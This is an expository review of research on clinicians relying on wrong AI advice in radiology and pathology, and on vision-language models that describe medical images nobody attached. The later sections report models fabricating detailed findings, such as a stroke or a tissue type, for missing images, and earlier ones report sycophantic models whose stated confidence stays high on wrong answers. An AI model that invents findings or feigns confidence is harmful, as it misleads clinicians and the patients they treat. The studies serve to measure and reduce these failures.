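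Taib and colleagues suggest that, since readers may dismiss false marks, vendors should prioritize avoiding missed cancers, but without increasing the number of marks. Lowering the cut-off would find more cancers by adding marks, so vendors would need a more accurate system to do both. The advice also depends on readers continuing to dismiss false marks, which the residents in Munich often failed to do.

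## Pathologists and wrong AI estimates

A radiologist who wrongly suspects cancer usually orders another test, which often exposes the mistake. If that test is a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue, and their report can lead directly to treatment. Accepting a false AI finding at this stage could do more harm, but there is much less research on how pathologists respond to one. In the most detailed experiment, pathologists estimated a percentage rather than making a diagnosis.

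In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Laboratories need this estimate before running many genetic tests on a tumour, because a test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may test an inadequate sample, and a false negative result may lead to the wrong treatment.

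The participants first estimated a percentage for each of 20 images without AI, then did the same images with AI after a two-week break. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest. Participants saw its percentage estimate and could switch on coloured dots showing how it had classified each cell.

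AI made the estimates more accurate overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

### What the 7% is a share of

Participants also abandoned some correct answers. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 cases, or 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI, a participant had been correct when working alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

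In another 29 cases, participants corrected a mistake by following the AI across the sequencing cut-off. Changing sides to agree with the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. Changing an estimate from 80% to a correct 60% reduces the average error but doesn't affect whether the laboratory runs the test, while a small change from 24% to 27% can.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, misreads it as a share of the cases where the pathologist was right at first, and says it represents "real patients receiving wrong answers", although the experiment had no patients. The share of initially correct answers that became wrong must be higher than 7%, and the share that participants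 gave up when the AI contradicted them must be higher still. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% only among the half of the images where it was less accurate, participants had at most about 280 chances to make this error and made it at least 14% of the time.

However, some of the 38 reversals may have happened by chance, since people's estimates vary from one look to the next and the study had no second round without AI for comparison. Rosbach and colleagues point out that an earlier review found similar rates, 6% to 11%, in other medical fields. This is weak support, because the rate depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how people respond.

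### Anchoring as a weighted average

Percentages are useful for studying anchoring because they show partial influence. A common model treats the final estimate as a mixture of the AI's value and the person's own:

**final estimate = *w* × AI value + (1 − *w*) × own value**

*w* is 0 for a person who ignores the AI and 1 for one who copies it. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to all 560 estimates and found weights of 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the participant's own first estimate. The AI's estimate therefore counted almost as much as the expert's own.

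Suppose that 10% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. A pathologist working alone would say 12%, but the AI says 50%. With a weight of 0.44, the final estimate is:

**0.44 × 50 + 0.56 × 12 ≈ 29**

The pathologist has moved less than halfway towards the AI's estimate, but their own estimate is now above 25%, so the laboratory would sequence a sample that has too few tumour cells.

The average weight is probably too high for this example, though. The AI's estimate had a fitted weight of only 0.30 when it was further from the truth than the participant's first estimate, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. With a weight of 0.30, the pathologist would say about 23%, just under the cut-off. So it seems participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but a bad estimate could still nearly double their own.

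Part of the weight may have nothing to do with the AI. Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, and a pathologist estimates 40% at first but 25% on a second look. If the AI's estimate is 20%, the formula gives a *w* of 0.75, even if the pathologist never saw it. An accurate AI and a careful second look tend to agree because both are close to the truth. This problem should be greatest when the AI is right, so the 0.30 for poor advice is probably better evidence of anchoring than the 0.74 for good advice.

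Experience offered some protection, as it did in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.51 and fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners. Participants who were more confident in their answers with AI also relied on it more. Confidence may make people less careful, or agreeing with the AI may make them more confident.

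### Ten seconds per image

Participants gave up a correct answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But their errors in these cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4.

This evidence for greater severity is weak. The errors varied widely within each group of 19, and by a rough calculation the averages differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance.

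Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the errors were larger because participants relied more on the AI when rushed. Across all the estimates, the AI's weight was higher with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41), and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly. But the increase is too small to explain much of the difference in severity. An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), gives the reliance for the reversals alone, which rose from 0.58 to 0.65. If we treat that as a rise of 0.07 in *w*, it would add eight points to the error only if the AI's and the pathologist's estimates were more than 100 points apart, which is impossible.

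The countdown also created artificial time pressure. The software blurred the image after 7.5 seconds, though participants could still submit an estimate afterward. Pathologists at work are usually short of time because they have many cases to finish, but they can choose to spend longer on a difficult one.

### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

Counting reversals misses the cases where the pathologist was wrong from the start and the AI made a similar mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) calls this false confirmation. The pathologist may become surer of the wrong answer and lose a chance to correct it. The paper's participants, images and design match those of the experiment above, so it appears to be another analysis of the same data and not independent evidence.

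The analysis covered estimates that were off by more than five points both with and without AI. It compared 78 cases where the AI's value was close to the participant's wrong first estimate with 139 where the AI's value was further away.

| | AI close to the wrong first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's value | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
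| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Participants thus seemed to give the AI more weight when it supported their mistake, and they felt more confident. However, the way Rosbach and colleagues selected cases could explain part of the difference in weights. In the group where the AI's estimate was close to the participant's first estimate, they kept only cases where both of these and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. This excluded cases where participants had moved to the other side of the true value, which were not excluded from the other group. It is also hard to tell whether a person followed the AI or their own first estimate when the two are similar. The difference in confidence is easier to interpret, although people may also feel more confident about images where they and the AI happen to agree.

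Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure weakened this bias. For each extra point between the AI's value and the first estimate, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's value without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. In the weighted-average formula, these figures equal 1 − *w*, so the AI's weight rose from 0.35 to 0.44. This is the same increase in reliance under time pressure that the other papers report, and it doesn't show that rushed pathologists are less prone to false confirmation.

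False confirmation could be important for tissue without cancer, because a harmless gland that looks malignant to a pathologist may well look malignant to an AI too. If the same harmless feature misled both, their agreement is much weaker evidence of cancer than agreement between two readers who make their mistakes independently.

### From percentages to diagnoses

Rosbach's participants estimated a percentage and never had to accept or reject a claim that cancer was present, so neither the 7% nor the fitted weights measure how often pathologists would accept a false claim. A pathologist estimating a percentage can settle on a figure between 12% and 50%, but can't compromise in that way when deciding whether a slide contains any cancer.

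*Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022) tested only correct AI advice. In the experiment, 116 pathologists and students assigned Gleason grades, which describe how aggressive a prostate cancer looks, to 12 biopsies. They were right 92% of the time with AI and 87% without it. Meyer and colleagues conclude that pathologists are willing to rely on AI "regardless of accuracy or explanations", because telling participants about the AI's accuracy and how it worked made no significant difference. But according to CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022), the AI was a mock-up that always gave the correct grade, so the result can't show that pathologists would follow wrong advice. The researchers also recruited through an open Facebook group and didn't verify that participants were pathologists or students.

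In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) asked pathologists to tell two types of liver cancer apart with help from an AI that sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis.

| Pathologists' accuracy | Easier cases | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| With a correct AI diagnosis | 98.2% | 94.7% |
| With a wrong AI diagnosis | 65.4% | 31.0% |

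The drop to 31% suggests that pathologists rely heavily on the AI when they are unsure, as the radiologists in the Brown experiment may have done with doubtful chest images. But the figures without AI cover all the cases at each level of difficulty, not just those the AI got wrong. Those slides may have been harder for pathologists too, so these differences probably overstate the effect of the wrong diagnoses. Every slide contained cancer, so a wrong answer meant naming the wrong type rather than finding cancer where there was none.

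*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) included normal tissue. Eight pathologists classified 115 biopsies from the larynx (the voice box) as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive cancer. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can turn into cancer. The study was a crossover with a washout of at least two weeks.

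The AI called three slides cancer when they showed only high-grade dysplasia, and the pathologists corrected all three. It never called a normal slide cancer, but it labeled 32% of the normal slides as dysplasia. Pathologists called 45% of the normal slides abnormal when reading alone and 30.5% with AI, so the AI reduced false findings on normal tissue overall. These averages don't show how often a false AI label led a pathologist to change a correct answer. Some of the "false" labels may also be debatable, because the line between normal tissue and low-grade dysplasia is subjective and the reference standard was the opinion of two experts.

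The clearest examples of over-reliance in the larynx study were five readings in which a pathologist had recognised an invasive cancer without AI but missed it after the AI gave a less serious diagnosis.

Pathologists don't always catch false labels. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues cite work in which researchers deliberately added false labels to images used for finding dividing cells, and experts failed to reject a significant number of them. But a label on a single cell is a much smaller claim than a cancer diagnosis, so experts may check it less carefully.

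### False alerts on benign prostate biopsies

The most relevant evidence comes from routine care. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, followed the introduction of a commercial AI system at three English hospitals. For 386 patients at two of the hospitals, pathologists recorded a full diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. If the pathologist and the AI disagreed about whether a biopsy was benign, a second pathologist helped decide.

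The AI flagged 22 of the 65 cases that ended with a benign diagnosis. Pathologists changed a benign diagnosis after seeing the AI's output in only two other cases. They changed one to low-grade cancer and the other to atypical small acinar proliferation, a label for small glands that look suspicious but don't justify a diagnosis of cancer. If the AI flagged both, pathologists kept their benign diagnosis after 22 of 24 alerts, and they may have been right to change the other two.

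This is encouraging, but the pathologists were specialists who had already committed to a diagnosis and could consult a colleague. The benign diagnosis may also have been wrong in some of the 22 cases, since the reference standard was only the final report.

The reference standard causes a bigger problem in the study's later stage, when pathologists could look at the AI's output while reading. The AI flagged only 13 of 127 benign cases in this stage, but if a false alert had persuaded a pathologist to report cancer, the study would have counted the alert as correct. Pathologists called 21% of cases benign in this stage and 23% before the hospitals introduced AI, which rules out a large rise in false diagnoses but not a small one.

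The low-grade cancer also shows how expecting AI output can change an initial reading. The pathologist had noticed the suspicious spot and thought it was probably benign, but had considered ordering a further stain. Knowing the AI's output was coming, the pathologist recorded a benign diagnosis and expected the AI to flag the spot if it needed the stain. The AI did flag it, and after further review the pathologist reported cancer. Without AI, this pathologist might have ordered the stain, so the initial diagnosis wasn't independent of the AI.

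### Checking the claim with another stain

A pathologist can often get new evidence about the exact spot that the AI flagged from tissue already in the laboratory, either by cutting deeper into the sample or by ordering immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour particular proteins. For example, benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells that cancerous glands lack, and a stain for the protein p63 shows whether this layer is present. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram may have to recall the woman to resolve it.

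*Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which pathologists regarded false alerts as useful warnings because the alerts highlighted areas that needed closer attention and further staining. A false alert handled this way takes some time and money but needn't lead to a false diagnosis.

At the three hospitals in Browning's study, the share of cases with a stain request fell from 36% before AI to 21% with it. The fall was significant at each hospital after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. Pathologists may have ordered extra stains because of false alerts but skipped even more when the AI found nothing suspicious. In their survey answers, they ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function. Skipping stains is efficient if the AI rarely misses cancer, but it also removes a check on the cancers the AI does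 miss.

There is little evidence on pathologists. None of these studies randomly assigned pathologists to see benign tissue with or without a false cancer alert. Many measure only the average benefit of AI. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2021), 14 readers agreed better with experts when they had AI, but an average like this can hide harm in the cases where the AI was wrong. Other studies don't test pathologists with AI at all, including *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), which calls automation bias in pathology an "incompletely characterised risk".

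The results for prostate biopsies may not apply to other tissue, because further stains don't always help. According to Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, no immunostain can distinguish the grades of dysplasia and cancer in the larynx. A pathologist who doubts the AI's diagnosis there has to rely on the tissue's appearance and perhaps a colleague's opinion.

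## Explanations and stated confidence attached to wrong advice

Many AI systems display a finding with extra information, such as an outline of the region that led to it, a similar past case, a confidence percentage or a written explanation. This information is meant to help clinicians decide when to believe the AI, but researchers have often measured how much clinicians trust it instead, and higher trust does harm if the finding is false. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies.

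### What a box or heatmap shows

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected the AI's output. One way to make it is to cover each part of the image in turn and record how much the output changes. If an AI system mistakes a nipple shadow for a lung nodule, the heatmap will correctly highlight the shadow, because the shadow produced the finding. The radiologist can then see which area affected the output, but not whether it contains a nodule. A box usually gives even less information, since it only marks the location of the claimed finding.

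The highlighted location can expose some errors, such as when a heatmap marks a blank corner of the film. But highlighting harmless anatomy that resembles disease may make a false finding more believable. In the Brown experiment, adding a box to a false "abnormal" label did not significantly reduce unnecessary CT requests.

### Boxes compared with similar cases

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment called "Care to Explain?", in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. They recruited 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents.

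Each physician read eight chest radiographs with a short clinical history. They looked at each image before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which they could accept, edit or reject. The advice was correct for six images and wrong for two, chosen at random. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The others saw a typical past example of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the image they were reading.

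| | Box on the image | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Neither explanation did much to protect physicians from wrong advice. They reached the correct diagnosis in only 107 of the 429 readings where the AI was wrong. They also spent about as long on wrong advice as on correct advice, so most of them probably didn't sense a problem.

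When the AI was right, accuracy was higher with boxes than with past cases. When it was wrong, the difference was small and not statistically significant, but there were too few of these readings to rule out a real difference. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with accuracy being anywhere from 11 percentage points lower to 6 points higher with boxes than with past cases.

RSNA reports that boxes made physicians quicker to trust the AI, whether or not it was right. The measure used was agreement with the AI divided by the time spent on its advice, so it rises when physicians decide faster, even if they agree no more often. Since accuracy with wrong advice was nearly the same for both explanations, faster decisions probably account for much of the result. The result is therefore only weak evidence that boxes lead physicians to accept more wrong advice.

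The experiment also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better or worse than none.

### A false pneumonia on a normal radiograph

Most of the wrong advice in this experiment named the wrong disease. But one of the eight radiographs was normal, and for some physicians the AI reported pneumonia in the lingula, a part of the left lung. Physicians were right in 151 of 164 readings (92%) when the AI correctly reported this image as normal, but in only 17 of 56 (30%) when it reported pneumonia.

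The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the false finding must have caused most of this 62-point gap. However, the comparison is with physicians who received a correct all-clear, and physicians reading without AI might have scored below 92%. The result also comes from a single radiograph, read mostly by trainees. Some of the 39 wrong answers may have named a disease other than pneumonia.

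The opposite error, missing a real finding, misled physicians about as often. Physicians were right in 10 of 48 readings when the AI labeled a radiograph normal even though it showed a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest).

On the normal radiograph, 11 of 28 physicians rejected the false pneumonia when they saw a past case, compared with 6 of 28 who saw a box. Those who saw the past case spent an average of 30 seconds on the advice, compared with 16 for those who saw the box. Comparing a normal lung with a typical pneumonia could plausibly help a reader notice that they look different. But a gap of five readings could easily be due to chance, and past cases had no consistent advantage on the other seven images.

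### When 80% does not mean 80%

The simulated AI also stated its confidence in each diagnosis as a percentage between 65 and 94. The researchers picked this number at random, so advice with 94% confidence was no more likely to be right than advice with 65%. The number had no clear effect on how confident physicians were in their own diagnoses or how useful they found the advice.

When the AI was right, its stated confidence seemed to affect which type of explanation helped more. Boxes helped non-radiologists more than past cases did only if the stated confidence was at least 80%, and helped radiologists more only if it was lower. However, the researchers had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical past cases to go with high confidence, so the explanations themselves may have caused this pattern instead of the stated confidence. There were too few readings with wrong advice to show whether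 high stated confidence makes a false finding harder to reject.

A real system's score normally carries information, but it is not necessarily a probability. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance of disease only if about 80% of the images that receive it show disease. A system is "calibrated" if it meets this condition at every score. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank images. Halving every score would turn an 80 into a 40 but leave the ranking unchanged, along with any measure of accuracy that depends only on the ranking.

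Even a calibrated score can mislead when the system moves to a new setting. Suppose developers calibrate a mammography system on a set of images in which half show cancer. A score of 80 then means odds of 4 to 1 that the woman has cancer. In screening, where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the odds before reading the image are 6 to 994 instead of even. If cancers and normal images look the same in both settings, the odds at a score of 80 become:

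**4 × 6/994 ≈ 0.024**

The chance is about 2%, so a radiologist who took the score literally would overestimate the risk more than 30-fold.

Language models can write a confidence figure as part of their answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested models on dental cases with misleading hints in the prompt. When the hints seemed to come from an authority, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a clinician could not have used it to identify the wrong ones.

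### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

Clinicians might discount wrong advice more readily if they believe a machine produced it. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Participants read eight chest radiographs, each accompanied by written findings and a suggested diagnosis. "Care to Explain?" later reused these radiographs. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the study attributed it to an AI system called CHEST-AI in half of the conditions and to an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson, in the other half. The advice was wrong for two of the eight images.

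Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI. Labeling the advice as AI did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy, though the study could have missed a moderate effect. Radiologists who express doubts about AI may therefore follow its advice as much as they would a colleague's, and surveys of their attitudes are a poor guide to how they respond to a false finding.

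Of the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% rejected neither, so as a group they rejected about half of the wrong advice. The other physicians rejected about 38% of it. Gaube and colleagues call those who rejected neither "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical", but two pieces of advice are too few to sort people into types. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each piece, 25% would reject both and 25% would reject neither, which is close to the observed 28% for each.

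When the advice was wrong, physicians did worse in "Care to Explain?" than in Gaube's study, with only a quarter of their diagnoses correct. This difference should not be attributed to the explanations, because the two studies scored answers differently. Gaube's team counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, while "Care to Explain?" also required the physician to supply the right diagnosis.

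*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, gave 223 physicians only correct advice, with or without arrows pointing to the abnormality. The arrows raised the accuracy of non-radiologists by 5.7 percentage points. The 3.4-point gain for radiologists was not significant. Because the advice was always correct, the arrows would have produced the same result if they had only made physicians more likely to accept it. The analysis also had to exclude the one normal radiograph, because it had no abnormality for arrows to mark.

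In the second study, physicians rated advice from the AI and the human about equally, possibly because none of the advice was wrong. For correct advice without arrows, the average rating of the AI's advice was 4.96 in the first study, where some of the advice was wrong, and 5.28 in the second. Ratings of the human's advice barely changed (5.28 and 5.26). Physicians may judge an AI more harshly than a colleague for making errors, though the two samples were separate and the studies took place two years apart.

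### Persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Written reasons can influence a clinician in ways that a box marking a finding can't, because they give the clinician an argument for the diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues. Ten readers interpreted chest images, including radiographs, CT, MRI and PET scans, from 100 patients in a Korean teaching collection. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses, first alone and then with one of two language models.

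GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images. GPT-4o was right in 27% when given the same details and the images themselves. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the expert descriptions, but the models also differed, so the study can't show how much of it came from the descriptions.

Better reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). Readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion if they had more expertise (0.54) or more confidence in their own answers (0.80). If a reader would otherwise accept a wrong suggestion 30% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise this to 42%, and one of 0.54 would lower it to 19%.

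The effect on wrong suggestions also looks larger than the effect on correct ones. The odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion was 1.71. For rejecting a correct one it was 0.79, which is equivalent to 1.27 for accepting it. If these figures are comparable, better reasons made readers more willing to agree overall and also made it harder for them to tell good suggestions from bad.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in the front of her chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. Its explanation, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that extended from the pleura into the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

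In another case, a diabetic man had mucormycosis, a serious fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed him at first, but all five chose the right diagnosis after seeing the model's answer. The reasons given in that answer scored 5 out of 5. A reader who judged the two answers by their reasons would have had little warning that one was wrong.

The study did not vary the quality of the reasons independently of the diagnosis. A model can probably write a better argument for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis is plausible, and readers would be more likely to accept a plausible diagnosis whatever reasons came with it. To separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of plausibility, researchers would have to show different readers strong or weak reasons for the same wrong diagnosis.

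Readers were more likely to make good use of the advice when model confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82). This suggests that the models' confidence was at least somewhat informative, unlike the random percentages in "Care to Explain?". Differences between the two set-ups might explain part of the association.

These readers were also choosing among diseases on abnormal images. Picking the wrong tumour is a different error from accepting a false finding on a normal image, and the odds ratios might be quite different if "no disease" were a likely answer.

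### Reasons that a reader can check

Explanations may instead help radiologists catch wrong advice, because a chain of reasons can include a statement that the image plainly contradicts, while a bare diagnosis gives them nothing to examine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest support for this view in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to read 20 cases either alone or with GPT-4 advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

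Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the model only weakly support this.

| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
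|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

(For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis in first place.)

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often when the model gave step-by-step reasons as when it gave little or no explanation. They didn't seem to check the reasons closely, since they followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasons were wrong as when they were right. Radiologists did better with the step-by-step format, probably in part because the model was right more often in that format. The advantage remained significant after adjusting for this, but there was no significant advantage in a separate analysis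 of cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

The table suggests that the list of five diagnoses was harmful. This is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five looks complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth. But the model was wrong on four cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and on seven when it gave the list, so the radiologists did not see the same wrong diagnoses in both formats.

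Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. A radiologist can still compare those reasons with the image, but finding no mistake in them does not show that the process behind the diagnosis was sound.

Clinicians can check AI advice best when the explanation points to something visible. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread, image-based explanations let readers find local errors by examining the lesion, and their confidence in the AI fell when they found one. These explanations were less useful for checking how the AI used the lesions to assign a cancer stage. Readers most trusted a different format, which resembled their own clinical reasoning, but this resemblance does not show that the reasoning is correct.

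When an image has no finding, a radiologist who looks can reject an explanation that describes a nodule where the lung is clear. But an explanation that describes a round, well-defined shadow may be accurate, because the patient's nipple can cast one. Checking the image will then seem to confirm the finding unless the radiologist knows what else could cause such a shadow. This may be why expertise protected Song's readers better than confidence did.

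## Language models that report findings in missing or blank images

A radiologist can check a box or a written explanation against the image, but this only helps if the AI's finding came from that image, and a language model's finding may not have. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, about images that nobody had attached. Most of the time, the models described the images anyway.

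### Questions about images nobody attached

The test has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest radiographs, brain MRI, handwriting and photographs of planets. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" Asadi and colleagues sent only the text and didn't mention that the image was missing. They counted a response as a mirage unless it noted the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and used GPT-5 to sort the responses.

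The main models were 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. On average, they produced mirages over 60% of the time. Telling them to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in tests with real images, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The models described the missing images in detail. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of the brain in an MRI scan that didn't exist. When asked to name the tissue on a missing pathology slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed features that supposedly supported its answer.

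Some mirages describe a normal image rather than a false finding. GPT-5 also wrote a full report on a missing chest radiograph and concluded that nothing was wrong. A clinician who trusted that report might miss a disease but would have no reason to order needless tests.

These rates come from the programming interface that other software uses to access the models. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps, but the rates became similar when Asadi and colleagues added "Number of attachments: 1" to the question. Hospital software could therefore make mirages more likely if it automatically adds a line like this even when an upload fails.

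### Why the imagined images often show disease

To see what findings the models tend to fabricate, Asadi and colleagues sent Gemini 3 Pro the same request 200 times for each of five image types: a chest radiograph, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They asked for a description and a final diagnosis. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but diseases together outnumbered both. Heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma were especially common.

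The wording of the requests probably contributed to this, since each one referred to "my" image, stated that there was one attachment, and demanded a diagnosis. All 1,000 responses came from one model and one template, so they don't show how often a failed upload would produce a false diagnosis in a hospital.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way companies train these models. In training, a model receives an image *V* and a question *Q*, and the training penalises it for giving a low probability to the correct answer *A*. A model that ignores the image can still do well if the question makes the answer easy to guess. Its lowest possible average penalty exceeds that of a model that uses the image by

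***I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)**

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the question is whether a radiograph shows a collapsed lung, and the correct answer is "no" 95% of the time. Even if the image settles the matter completely, using it lowers the average penalty by only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Training then gives the model only a weak incentive to look.

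Ordinary training also never includes a question whose image is missing, so nothing teaches the model what to do in that case. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

***p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v***

Here *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the estimated probability of image *v* given question *q*. Images often enter public collections because they show something noteworthy, so the imagined image will tend to show disease. This explanation fits the results for Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody has tested it by training models on collections with different shares of normal images.

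Experiments support the explanation based on missing examples better than the one based on weak incentives. Ahmed and colleagues rewarded models for giving the correct answer a higher probability with the right image than with wrong ones. This should have fixed the incentive, but mirages stayed about as common as before. They became much rarer only after training on blank and wrong images, with refusal as the correct answer.

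### How a mirage differs from an invented detail

Language models also invent details in images they do receive. A model might read a chest radiograph mostly correctly but add a small nodule that isn't there. Asadi and colleagues call this a hallucination, and use "mirage" for cases where the model receives no image and makes up the whole description.

A mirage can be correct. If the model reports a normal chest radiograph from a missing or blank image, and the patient's actual radiograph is normal, the report will contain no errors. The clinician may take it as a second opinion on the image, but it is only a guess about what such images usually show.

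A clinician's ability to catch an invented finding depends mostly on having the real image. A radiologist editing a report normally has it on screen and can look for each finding, whether the model invented one detail or all of them. But a doctor who pastes a question into a chatbot and doesn't notice that the image upload failed may have only the description. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions written with and without an image, so reading the text more carefully is unlikely to help.

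A model may also ignore an image it did receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from the internal activity of two open models. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and trained simple classifiers to recognise such answers. On radiology questions, the basic classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing matched pairs of answers raised this to at least 96%, but a hospital would usually have only one answer to judge.

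The label "mirage-like" is also questionable for normal images. A model that correctly calls a normal radiograph normal may give the same answer by default when it has no image. Ben-Levi and colleagues would count its answer about the radiograph as mirage-like, although the model may have used the image properly.

### High test scores without images

Models can pass medical image tests without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs, with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

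The model had learned from 100,000 examples which answers tend to be right in this collection, for instance from the way question writers phrase the correct option. The radiologists were trying to answer from the images. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret a chest radiograph, let alone do so better than a radiologist, and a company could report such a score in good faith.

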